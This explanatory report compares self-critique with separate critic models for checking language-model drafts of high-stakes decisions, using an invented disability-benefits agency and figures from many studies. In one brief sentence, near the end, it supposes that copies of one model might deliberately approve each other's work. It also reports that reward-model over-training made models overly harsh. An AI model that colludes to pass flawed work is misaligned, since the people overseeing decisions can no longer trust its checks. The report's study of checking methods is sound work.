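# Separate critic models and self-critique for checking language model outputs in high-stakes decisions

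## Critics, self-critique and the decision to be checked

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request. When an organisation uses one to draft a high-stakes decision, such as a diagnosis, a ruling on a benefit claim or a change to critical software, something ought to check the draft before anyone acts on it. The model that writes the draft is the *generator*. A *critic* is a model that reads the draft and reports any problems. In *self-critique*, the generator checks its own draft. A *separate critic* has different weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Self-critique requires little more than a second request. A separate critic takes money, data and upkeep, so it is worth using only if it catches errors that self-critique misses.

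In an invented example, an agency's model drafts 10,000 disability-benefit decisions a year, and 1,000 of them are wrong. That error rate is plausible. *The cost of not getting Personal Independent Payment decisions right* (2024) covers the 780,000 claims made in 2019/20 for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a British disability benefit. It reports that 92,200 claimants got a changed award after asking for a reconsideration and another 59,400 won on appeal, about 19% in total. Some of those changes probably reflect new evidence rather than a mistake, and the count omits errors that nobody challenged, so the figure is only a rough guide to the error rate.

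A check that approved every draft would judge 90% of the agency's cases correctly but catch no errors. The agency therefore learns very little from a single accuracy figure. It needs to know how often the critic passes a wrong draft (a *false acceptance*) and how often it objects to a correct one (a *false alarm*).

### What a critic reads and what it writes

A critic takes in a question and a draft answer. At the agency, the question is the claimant's file and the rules, and the draft is the proposed ruling. The critic's output varies a good deal, and the simplest kind is a verdict. For example, the prompt in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instructs a model to go through a solution step by step, look for contradictions with the problem's conditions, and end with a fixed line declaring the solution correct or incorrect. A critic that outputs a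 verdict or a score, with or without reasons, is a *verifier*.

Fuller critiques also include the location of the fault, an explanation of why it is a fault, and advice. The code critic in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) writes an analysis of strengths and weaknesses, then suggestions, then a judgment of correct or incorrect. The critic in *CriticGEC* (2026), built for Chinese grammar, locates errors, explains their causes and suggests revisions. Its training critiques average 72 characters, compared with about 54 for the sentences under review. At the agency, a critic might reject a ruling because its fourth paragraph relies on a medical report that a later report contradicts, and advise a new assessment of mobility. An official can check that in a few minutes, whereas a bare "reject" would leave her to search the whole file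 for the fault.

Finding a fault is one ability and fixing it is another. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, reported that the models of the day struggled to find logical mistakes even in unambiguous cases, yet did better on all five of their reasoning tasks once the researchers supplied the location. The two abilities need not rise together. In tests on older models, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of errors and corrected 26.8%, while a Claude model detected only 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. (A model can correct more than it detects, presumably because a second attempt sometimes comes out right without any diagnosis.)

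*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models correct faults that they don't have to find themselves. A rule-based program listed every constraint that a text still broke, such as a word count or a forbidden word, and each of 19 models had up to eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a small open model to 99.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The best models of 2026 can therefore correct mechanical faults almost perfectly when the faults are correctly reported. The experiment did not measure whether they can correct a misjudged disability, which is harder to repair than a word count.

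Rewriting a draft in response to a critique is called *refinement*, and it can do damage. Xie and colleagues describe it with two probabilities: the chance *k* that a right draft stays right, and the chance *r* that a wrong draft becomes right. If a share *p* of drafts is right at the start, the share after one round is

*p*·*k* + (1 − *p*)·*r*.

In the simulation of a strong critic, *k* is 0.9, *r* is 0.3 and only 10% of first drafts are right, so one round of refinement raises the share of right drafts to 36%. The same critic would make the benefits agency's rulings less accurate. The agency's drafts start at 90% right, and refining every case once would lower that to 84%, because it would repair 300 wrong rulings but spoil 900 right ones. With *r* at 0.3, the agency avoids a net loss only if refinement spoils no more than about 3% of its right drafts. The agency therefore has a strong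 reason to let a critic flag cases for a person, and to hold back automatic rewriting until someone has measured how often it repairs wrong drafts and spoils right ones in the agency's own work.

### Degrees of separation

Checkers differ in how much they have in common with the generator.

| Arrangement | What the checker shares with the generator | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | The weights and everything written so far | The model drafts a ruling, then receives a request to look for mistakes in it |
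| Fresh context | The weights | The same model receives the file and the ruling in a new conversation, without the exchange that produced the ruling |
| Same base model, trained further | The original training | A copy of the model becomes a critic through further training, perhaps on past rulings |
| Another model family | Possibly much of the same public text | A model from a different developer reads the file and the ruling |
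| No language model | Nothing, unless the generator supplies its inputs | A program recalculates the award from dates and income |

Critique in the same conversation and critique in a fresh context are both self-critique, since the model's weights do not change. *LOCI* (2026), which describes a system for answering questions about images, argues that a self-critic can miss its own errors because critic and generator have the same underlying biases. This is the reason to move further down the table. The agency wants a low *error correlation*, meaning that the two models' mistakes fall on the same cases no more often than chance would give. Separating the models may not achieve this. Two developers may have trained on much the same text, and their models may then misread the same kind of medical report. The table ranks arrangements by what they share, so the agency still has to measure how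 often their errors coincide.

The checks in the bottom row are the safest for narrow points. A program that counts words or adds up income gives the same answer every time and has no stake in the draft, but its verdict can still be wrong if its input is wrong. *Grading the Graders* (2026) sorts verifiers by the ground truth on which their verdicts rest, and traces every failure in its catalogue to that ground truth rather than to the judging. One verifier passed all 42 of its unit cases but still went wrong because the language model under test had given it the wrong subproblems. Even in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a mathematical proof, a language model may have written the statement being proved. At the agency, a calculator given a misread income figure will confirm the wrong award.

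### From Constitutional AI to trained critics

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an early use of self-critique, by the AI company Anthropic, to make a model less harmful without human labels for harm. The researchers gave the model prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour. In the same conversation, they asked it to identify what was harmful in its last response, then to rewrite that response. Each round used one of 16 written principles, chosen at random. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when asked for a revision without a critique. A better revision is therefore poor evidence that the critique behind it was accurate, which matters when an official will rely on the critique.

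Trained critics date from 2022, when Saunders, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned models to criticise summaries (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). In 2024, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues described CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for code, which started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). The grammar critic of *CriticGEC* appeared in November 2026.

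### How training makes a critic

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate examples. Developers collect inputs paired with the outputs they want, then adjust the model's weights to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of those outputs more probable. For *CriticGEC*, the input is an instruction, a source sentence and a candidate correction, and the target output is a critique. This method requires finished critiques as examples, and the model learns to reproduce their flaws as well as their strengths.

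*Reinforcement learning* can train a critic without example critiques. The critic writes several critiques of the same draft, each critique receives a score, called the *reward*, and training makes the high-scoring critiques more probable. Xie and colleagues based the reward on whether the generator, after reading the critique, produced a program that passed all its tests.

Where no test can compute a score, developers often train a *reward model*. People rate or compare outputs, a model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward, so a reward model is a kind of verifier. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers these methods at book length. For Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the revised responses, trained a reward model on comparisons made by a model for harmlessness and by people for helpfulness, and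 then used reinforcement learning against that reward model. Training too long against a reward model is a standard hazard, and in their work it produced models that were overly harsh or that told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most hostile prompts. A critic can likewise learn to write what the reward model scores highly, whether or not it is true.

### What makes a decision high-stakes

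A disability ruling is high-stakes partly because mistakes do a lot of harm and are hard to undo. A claimant wrongly denied benefits may fall into debt long before anyone corrects the error. In *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026), staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs say that a tool meant to speed up claims makes mistakes that can lead to benefits being delayed or denied.

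People learn late, or never, whether such a decision was correct. British social security cases that closed between April and June 2026 were 37 weeks old on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). At hearings in that quarter, tribunals overturned 67% of the PIP decisions before them. Over five years, however, hearings overturned only 3% of all initial PIP decisions that followed an assessment (*Personal Independence Payment*, 2026), because most decisions never reach a tribunal. Neither figure is an error rate, because people who continue to a hearing are likely to have stronger cases than those who give up, and a claimant who received too much has little reason to appeal. *Outcome labels*, which are based on what happened after a decision, are therefore scarce as well as slow. At the 3% rate, the invented agency would get about 300 reversals a year. If tribunals overturned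 two-thirds of the decisions they heard, they would uphold about 150 more, and the remaining 9,550 or so would have no verdict from a hearing.

Experts can also disagree widely. Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026), in *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, describe a study in which psychiatrists assessed one hypothetical claimant from identical information. Eight found no impairment, ten found partial impairment and four found no capacity for work. In their own data, 40 psychiatrists gave 280 ratings of 55 real claimants. Reliability, which would be 1 if every difference in ratings came from the claimants, was 0.46 for mental functions and 0.26 for the capacity to do suitable alternative work. Cabral and Dillender (2025), in *Doctors as Gatekeepers in Social Insurance*, used the random assignment of doctors in workers' compensation insurance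 to estimate that a doctor one standard deviation more generous than average raises a claimant's later cash benefits by about 21%. The agency's 1,000 wrong decisions are therefore an assumption, since a real agency could not list its wrong decisions and two of its best assessors would produce different lists.

Few of these difficulties arise in mathematics and code, where most experiments on critics have been done. Xie and colleagues chose code because test cases give a clear measure of success. Tests also run quickly. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (2026) reviews earlier work and finds that it centred on fact-checking and mathematics, and that checks such as running tests do not directly address open-ended decisions. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) suggests the term "semi-verifiable" for domains of open-ended questions. A benefits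 ruling contains dates and sums that can be checked, along with an estimate of how far someone can walk without pain, which cannot.

That mixture affects how well a model detects its own errors. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared how often five older models revised wrong answers and right ones. On a test with objective answers, they revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, though their overall scores barely changed. On a subjective rating task, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, which is close to no detection. Results from code probably apply better to the agency's arithmetic than to its medical judgments.

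### Three questions to keep apart

People who ask whether a trained critic is "better" than self-critique tend to treat three questions as one: whether it catches more errors, whether its errors are more independent of the generator's, and what data it needs. A trained critic can be better on one of these and worse on another.

Suppose self-critique catches 500 of the agency's 1,000 wrong rulings. One trained critic catches 600, including all of those 500, so running both checks catches 600. A second critic catches only 400, but self-critique missed 300 of them, so those two checks together catch 800. If false alarms are equal, the second critic adds more to self-critique, but an agency that compared the critics only by how many errors each catches alone would choose the first.

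Whether either critic is possible depends on the available data. The agency has thousands of old decisions, many with a *rationale*, the written reasons recorded at the time. It has few outcome labels, and experts who could label more would disagree with one another. *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation* notes that trained verifiers need costly annotation and may not generalize when the cases change, as they would whenever the legislature rewrote the benefit rules.

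## Setting up self-critique and finding where it fails

Self-critique is cheap, so an organisation can try it before paying for anything else. How many errors it catches depends partly on how it is set up, but some failures occur with any set-up.

### A basic procedure

Setting up self-critique begins with the drafting prompt. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found that many studies had overstated the benefit of self-correction. Some gave the model a poor prompt for its first answer and a good one for the revision. Others used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which nobody can do in practice. If the benefits agency wants the model to compare every date in a ruling with the claimant's file, that instruction should go into both the drafting prompt and the checking prompt.

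The check should take place in a fresh context. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes a simple version in which the model receives only the finished text and a list of five things to check: factual accuracy, internal consistency, whether the text would work in its intended setting, whether a reader could misunderstand it, and whether anything important is missing. The agency's reviewer would also need the claimant's file and the benefit rules.

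Splitting the draft into small claims also helps. Kamoi and colleagues found that self-correction without outside help works in a few kinds of task, mainly those where the answer divides into parts that are easy to check one at a time, such as a list of politicians born in New York. In a benefits ruling, this suits the dates, sums and quotations but not the overall judgment of disability.

Song's evidence that a new session helps is thin. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and five errors were then planted in each. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation 27.1%, and a second review in that conversation 21.7%. Only the difference between the new session and the second review was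 statistically significant. A new session that also included the original request scored 23.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Song excluded one run of the single review because its records might not be unedited model output. With that run included, the new session would have scored significantly higher than the single review. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up that adds reviewers from other developers, also finds no significant advantage over a single review.

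The new session found only 27% of the planted errors and 40% of the most serious ones. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because an automatic rule matched the model's findings to the planted errors by location and keywords and could have missed some matches.

### The early results

Researchers had hoped self-critique would work better, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested models that revised their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models struggled to improve their answers and sometimes did worse after revising.

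Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, looked for the cause by testing GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld requires a plan to stack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task in disguised vocabulary. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged it in a separate request. If it judged the solution wrong, it received the critique and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4's verdict with that of a program that always judges these puzzles correctly, and the program reported only whether each attempt was correct.

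| Puzzle | Right at first attempt | Right after self-critique | Right with the program as checker | Valid solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

Self-critique made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected good solutions. A checker that rejected 96% of valid work would object to about 8,600 of the agency's 9,000 correct rulings. An accuracy figure would also be misleading here. GPT-4's verdicts on Mystery Blocksworld were right 80% of the time, but only because 397 of the 500 plans were wrong and it rejected nearly every plan.

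The wording of the critiques contributed little. Stechly and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times without feedback and let the program pick out any correct answer. This solved 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% of the puzzles, about as many as the version with feedback. Most of the benefit came from many attempts and a reliable checker, which strengthens the case for giving the agency's dates, sums and eligibility thresholds to an ordinary program.

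Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the wider literature and reached a similar view, finding no convincing case of a model improving its answers to general tasks using feedback it produced through prompting alone. Self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after fine-tuning on large datasets, often of more than 100,000 examples. Like Tyen and colleagues, they found that models were better at fixing faults than at finding them, so they recommend measuring the quality of critiques directly. They also recommend comparing self-correction with other methods that use the same amount of computation, such as a majority vote over several answers.

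The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. It is more useful to ask which causes of failure remain.

### What the conversation does to a verdict

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's rating of an action depends on where the action appears. *Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the layout of the conversation presents it as the model's own. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rate actions such as changes to a program on a numerical scale. Each model gave its rating in the same response as the action, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a new conversation where the user's message contained the action.

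For code, the researchers could compare the ratings with the truth, because tests showed which changes worked. They measured how well the ratings separated right from wrong code by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For code by GPT-5, the reported AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. A wrong change therefore outranked a right one in about 1% of pairs in the new conversation and about 11% in the same response. The ratings of wrong code rose more than those of right code, which makes errors harder to catch.

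In a new conversation, the model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the code to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias came from the structure of the conversation, and giving the model more room to reason did not consistently reduce it.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. It was much weaker, and often absent, when a model rated code from a different model, even if the conversation presented that code as the rater's own. AUROC for such code was 0.99 in both layouts where the bias had appeared. The agency's checker could therefore score well on a fixed set of old rulings and then do worse on the model's own drafts. The test needs to use drafts the model has just written, in the same layout the agency will use in practice.

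This may explain why Song found so little benefit from a new session. Song planted the errors, so the reviewer in the original conversation was not judging its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so we don't know how large the effect is in long working conversations, but they describe the problem as relatively easy to avoid by moving the material into a new context. Doing so takes almost no effort, and there is good evidence for it.

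### Planted errors and natural ones

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related effect in how models continue a text. He placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, then counted how often the model still reached the correct result. Some errors were as plain as "1 + 1 = 3". Tsui defines the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

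The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length. For every 100 errors that a model recovered from in a user's message, it recovered from only about 36 in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could make the correction but did not start it. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which seldom show a writer making a mistake and then fixing it. Fine-tuning one model on 5,306 examples with such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

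The headline figure probably overstates the problem for current models. Tsui found a small or negative blind spot in reasoning models, whose training data contains many corrections. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found that a range of open models, including models with no special training for long reasoning, often corrected errors planted in their reasoning. However, self-attribution bias persists in reasoning models, so a model that readily corrects itself while working can still rate its finished work too highly.

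Planted errors also make self-critique look better than it is, because the model often knows the right answer. Tsui ran a second test with errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When he presented those errors as part of the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch. If the same range held at the benefits agency, moving the check out of the model's own turn would catch 43 to 108 of its 1,000 wrong rulings, and most of the others must have another cause.

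### A preference for its own text

Asking a model to critique its draft in a new conversation hides who wrote it, but the model may still recognise its own wording. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) studied *self-preference*, in which a model scores its own text above other text that people consider equally good. GPT-4 could tell its own news summaries from those of people and two other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to get better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. This suggests that recognition causes self-preference, though the researchers don't claim to have proved it. Khullar and colleagues cite a simpler explanation from earlier work, that a model gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, which includes its own.

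Some self-preference is justified, because a strong model often does write the better answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated justified from unjustified self-preference by using questions in mathematics, factual knowledge and code that have known answers. Each model compared its own answer with another model's, without being told which was its own. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model they tested, preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Stronger models made fewer errors but tended to favour their own wrong answers more heavily.

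Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference but did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias. The agency should ask its checker to reason before giving a verdict, since this takes few resources and helps with one of the two problems.

The 86% could come from repeated misreading rather than favouritism. A model that misreads a problem when solving it may misread it again when checking, and then the wrong answer looks right no matter which model wrote it. To distinguish this from favouritism, an experiment has to show each checker wrong answers from many models.

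### Errors that survive a fresh context

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with six small open models that read both images and text. The models answered questions from five medical datasets, such as what a scan shows and where, and each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. False acceptances were more common than false alarms in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, whereas GPT-4 had mostly erred by rejecting good puzzle solutions. An organisation therefore cannot assume it knows which way its checker will err.

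Next, every model judged every wrong answer from all six models, with the source hidden, for a total of 122,364 judgments. After adjustment for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a checker would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. A checker that accepted half of other models' errors would accept about 70% of its own at a ratio of 2.3 and about 89% at a ratio of 8.5.

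The checkers' general preference for their own text does not fully explain this. In a further test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they favoured their own answers in both groups, but the advantage was on average 7 percentage points larger for wrong answers. Across the six models, it ranged from 7 points smaller for wrong answers to 26 points larger.

The researchers then hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. By a stricter count, the new answer was correct in only 125 of the 1,503 cases (8.3%) where the original was wrong. This undermines the popular safeguard of having a model do the work twice and trusting the answer if both attempts agree.

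Repeating the check did not help either. In a five-round loop, the model received its checker's verdict and explanation and then answered again. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, and the loop corrected no more than 6%. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

These models are much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the task is hard for them. Their false acceptance rates were also 22 to 34 percentage points lower on the ordinary images the researchers sampled. The 71% figure is therefore not a forecast for the agency. The finding that a model most easily accepts its own errors is more likely to carry over, because it held for all six models.

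### MirageCheck

Jin and colleagues also designed a better form of self-critique, *MirageCheck*, which uses the same model throughout, with no extra training. It applies only to answers that an ordinary check has already accepted. It replaces the broad question "is this right?" with a narrow one that the evidence can settle.

1. In a fresh context, the model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. This produces a rival answer.
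2. In the *Contrast* step, the model sees the two answers but not the image. It writes a neutral question that would tell them apart. If one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question might ask on which side the shadow lies.
3. In the *Measure* step, a fresh context receives the image and the new question but neither answer. The model records what it observes, and nothing later can change that record.
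4. In the *Bind* step, the model reads the record alongside the two answers, in random order and without labels, and chooses the one that the record supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model chooses it.

The rival answer is used only to show what needs checking. It never counts as a vote, because it is often wrong too.

Across all models and datasets, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance from 71.0% to 44.8%. The best competing method, which has the model describe the image before it sees the proposed answer, reached 59.4%. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. MirageCheck needs about nine requests per case, but a majority vote over nine ordinary checks did worse. On the cases where both methods gave a verdict, the vote accepted 76% of wrong answers and MirageCheck accepted 56%. The Contrast step matters most. In a test on part of one dataset, removing it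 raised false acceptance from 53% to 72%.

MirageCheck also raises more false alarms than an ordinary self-check. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, false acceptance fell from 72.5% to 40.3%, while false alarms rose from 14.8% to 31.4%. At those rates, an ordinary self-check at the agency would catch 275 of the 1,000 wrong rulings and raise about 1,330 false alarms. MirageCheck would catch 597 and raise about 2,830. In both cases, about 17% of the flagged rulings would be wrong, so officials using MirageCheck would catch about twice as many errors but have to read about twice as many files. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much an hour of an official's time costs and how much harm a wrongful denial does.

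MirageCheck also prevented the five-round loop from making answers worse, but it did not correct many wrong ones. Average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it began.

The procedure could be adapted to documents. Suppose the draft ruling states that a claimant can walk 200 metres, and a second attempt gives 50. In the Contrast step, the model would ask what walking distances the medical reports record, and on what dates. It would then answer in a fresh context, using only the file, and an official could check the result in a minute. However, Jin and colleagues tested the procedure only on images, and they note that it cannot help when the deciding information is outside the material the model sees. In this example, it would fail if that information were in a specialist's report missing from the file.

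### Three causes, and how to tell them apart

Self-critique fails for at least three reasons, and a fresh context addresses only the first. First, the model rates a draft more highly when the draft is in its own earlier turn. A fresh context largely removes this bias. Second, the model rates familiar text more highly, and the wording is just as familiar in a new conversation. Reasoning before the verdict weakens this effect. Third, the model lacks some of the knowledge it needs, including facts it has never learned and details it cannot make out. These gaps remain in a fresh context.

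The benefits agency could estimate how much each one matters with a few hundred new drafts that its best assessors have marked right or wrong. To measure commitment, it would run the same check on each draft in the original conversation and in a fresh one, then compare the error rates. To look for a preference, it would mix in wrong rulings from another source and see whether the model accepts its own wrong rulings more readily. If it does, that could reflect either a preference or missing knowledge, because the model's own errors are also the ones that match its gaps in knowledge. Jin and colleagues could not fully separate the two either.

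To test for missing knowledge, the agency would have the model draft each wrong ruling again from the file, without seeing the first ruling, and count how often it repeats the mistake. If the rate were as high as the 79% in the medical experiment, about 790 of the 1,000 wrong rulings would have the same or a compatible error in the new draft. A better prompt might still correct some of them, as MirageCheck did. For the others, the agency would need a check that uses something the generator lacks, such as a calculation, a missing document, a person or a model that makes mistakes on different cases.

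## Working out what an independent second check is worth

A second model helps on the cases where it does not repeat the first model's mistake. For the benefits agency, the usual argument for adding one has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A wrong ruling gets past the check only if the generator makes a mistake and the critic makes the same one.
2. The generator is wrong on 10% of cases, and so is the critic.
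3. The critic is no more likely to be wrong on a case that the generator got wrong than on any other case.
4. Therefore both are wrong on 10% of 10% of cases, and only 100 of the 1,000 wrong rulings get through.

The agency can measure the error rates in the second premise. The third premise does most of the work, and it is usually false.

### The chance that both fail

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every ruling is either "award" or "refuse", and that the critic decides each case from the file and objects when its answer differs from the draft. If both models are wrong, they have then made the same mistake. Call the generator's error rate *p*₁ and the critic's *p*₂, and let *ρ* be their error correlation, which is 0 when the mistakes coincide only by chance. The share of cases on which both are wrong is

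*p*₁·*p*₂ + *ρ*·√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))·√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If each mistake scores 1 and each right answer scores 0, the covariance of the two models' scores is the share of cases where both are wrong minus *p*₁·*p*₂, the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots in the formula, gives *ρ*, and rearranging gives the result. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the formula to two models that judge the same fixed set of false claims, but it holds for any two yes-or-no events. The two models cannot both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the joint rate never exceeds the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂.

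For the agency's 10,000 cases, the formula gives these results:

| Critic | Wrong rulings that pass | Wrong rulings caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% error, *ρ* = 0 | 100 | 900 | 900 |
| 10% error, *ρ* = 0.26 | 334 | 666 | 666 |
| 10% error, *ρ* = 0.36 | 424 | 576 | 576 |
| 5% error, *ρ* = 0.36 | 285 | 715 | 215 |
| 10% error, *ρ* = 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

With a moderate correlation of 0.36, the critic lets through more than four times as many errors as independence would imply. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would catch another 90 errors. Halving the critic's error rate instead would catch another 139 and remove more than half of the false alarms, so a more accurate critic can be worth more than a more independent one. A critic whose error rate stayed at 10% would need a correlation of about 0.21 to let through as few as 285 errors, and it would still raise 715 false alarms.

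The independence argument also becomes weaker as models improve. When the generator and critic have the same error rate *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the critic misses a share *p* + *ρ*(1 − *p*) of the generator's errors, which approaches *ρ* as *p* shrinks. If both models were wrong on 1% of cases, the critic would miss 1% of the generator's errors under independence, but about 37% at a correlation of 0.36.

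A real critic usually reads the draft before it decides, and a persuasive draft could raise the correlation. Using the same model for both jobs probably raises it too. Jin and colleagues found, with medical images, that a model can accept its own errors more readily than other models' errors. Copies of one model might also deliberately approve each other's work, and tests of ordinary mistakes might not reveal this.

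### Programs written separately

Engineers tested the third premise long before language models existed. In *N-version programming*, several people separately write programs to do the same job, and the computer takes a vote among the outputs. Some safety systems used a version of this in the 1980s. For example, the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much.

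*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random tests and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the 27 versions, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of tests. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent.

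About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Programs from different universities also failed together, so the joint failures did not come from one department's teaching.

Knight and Leveson consider the possibility that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, which alone can produce a sizeable correlation. Suppose 2,000 of the agency's files are hard, and the generator and the critic are each wrong on 42% of those and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 353 hard files and 3 easy ones. That makes 356 joint failures instead of 100, a correlation of 0.28, even though the two models may have nothing in common. More evidence in the hard files might reduce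 errors of this kind, but switching to a critic from another developer would not.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They obtained 48 working versions from five coding systems, using models from several developers and three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points, but the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

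Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 across all possible groups of three. But those averages overstate the benefit, because one bad version failed 10,469 times and a vote easily overrules it. At the 95th percentile, the count fell only from 429 to 419. Voting removed rare faults in individual versions but had little effect on the fault that versions shared. Similarly, a second model may catch the generator's occasional slips for the agency but miss a misreading of the rules that both models share.

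Both experiments used one small program, and Knight and Leveson conclude only that separate versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, not that they are useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. An agency with a 10% error rate could test that assumption more easily, because joint failures would be common enough to count.

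### How often language models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models, measuring how often each pair chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same developer matched more often, but a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

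The 60% figure is the share of cases with the same wrong answer among those both models get wrong. The formula's *ρ* instead measures how strongly the models' mistakes tend to fall on the same cases, whether or not their answers match. Both numbers matter if a ruling has more than two possible outcomes, such as several levels of award. At a correlation of 0.36, both models are wrong on 424 cases. If the 60% figure applied, their answers would match on about 254 of these. The other 170 would trigger an objection because the two wrong answers differ.

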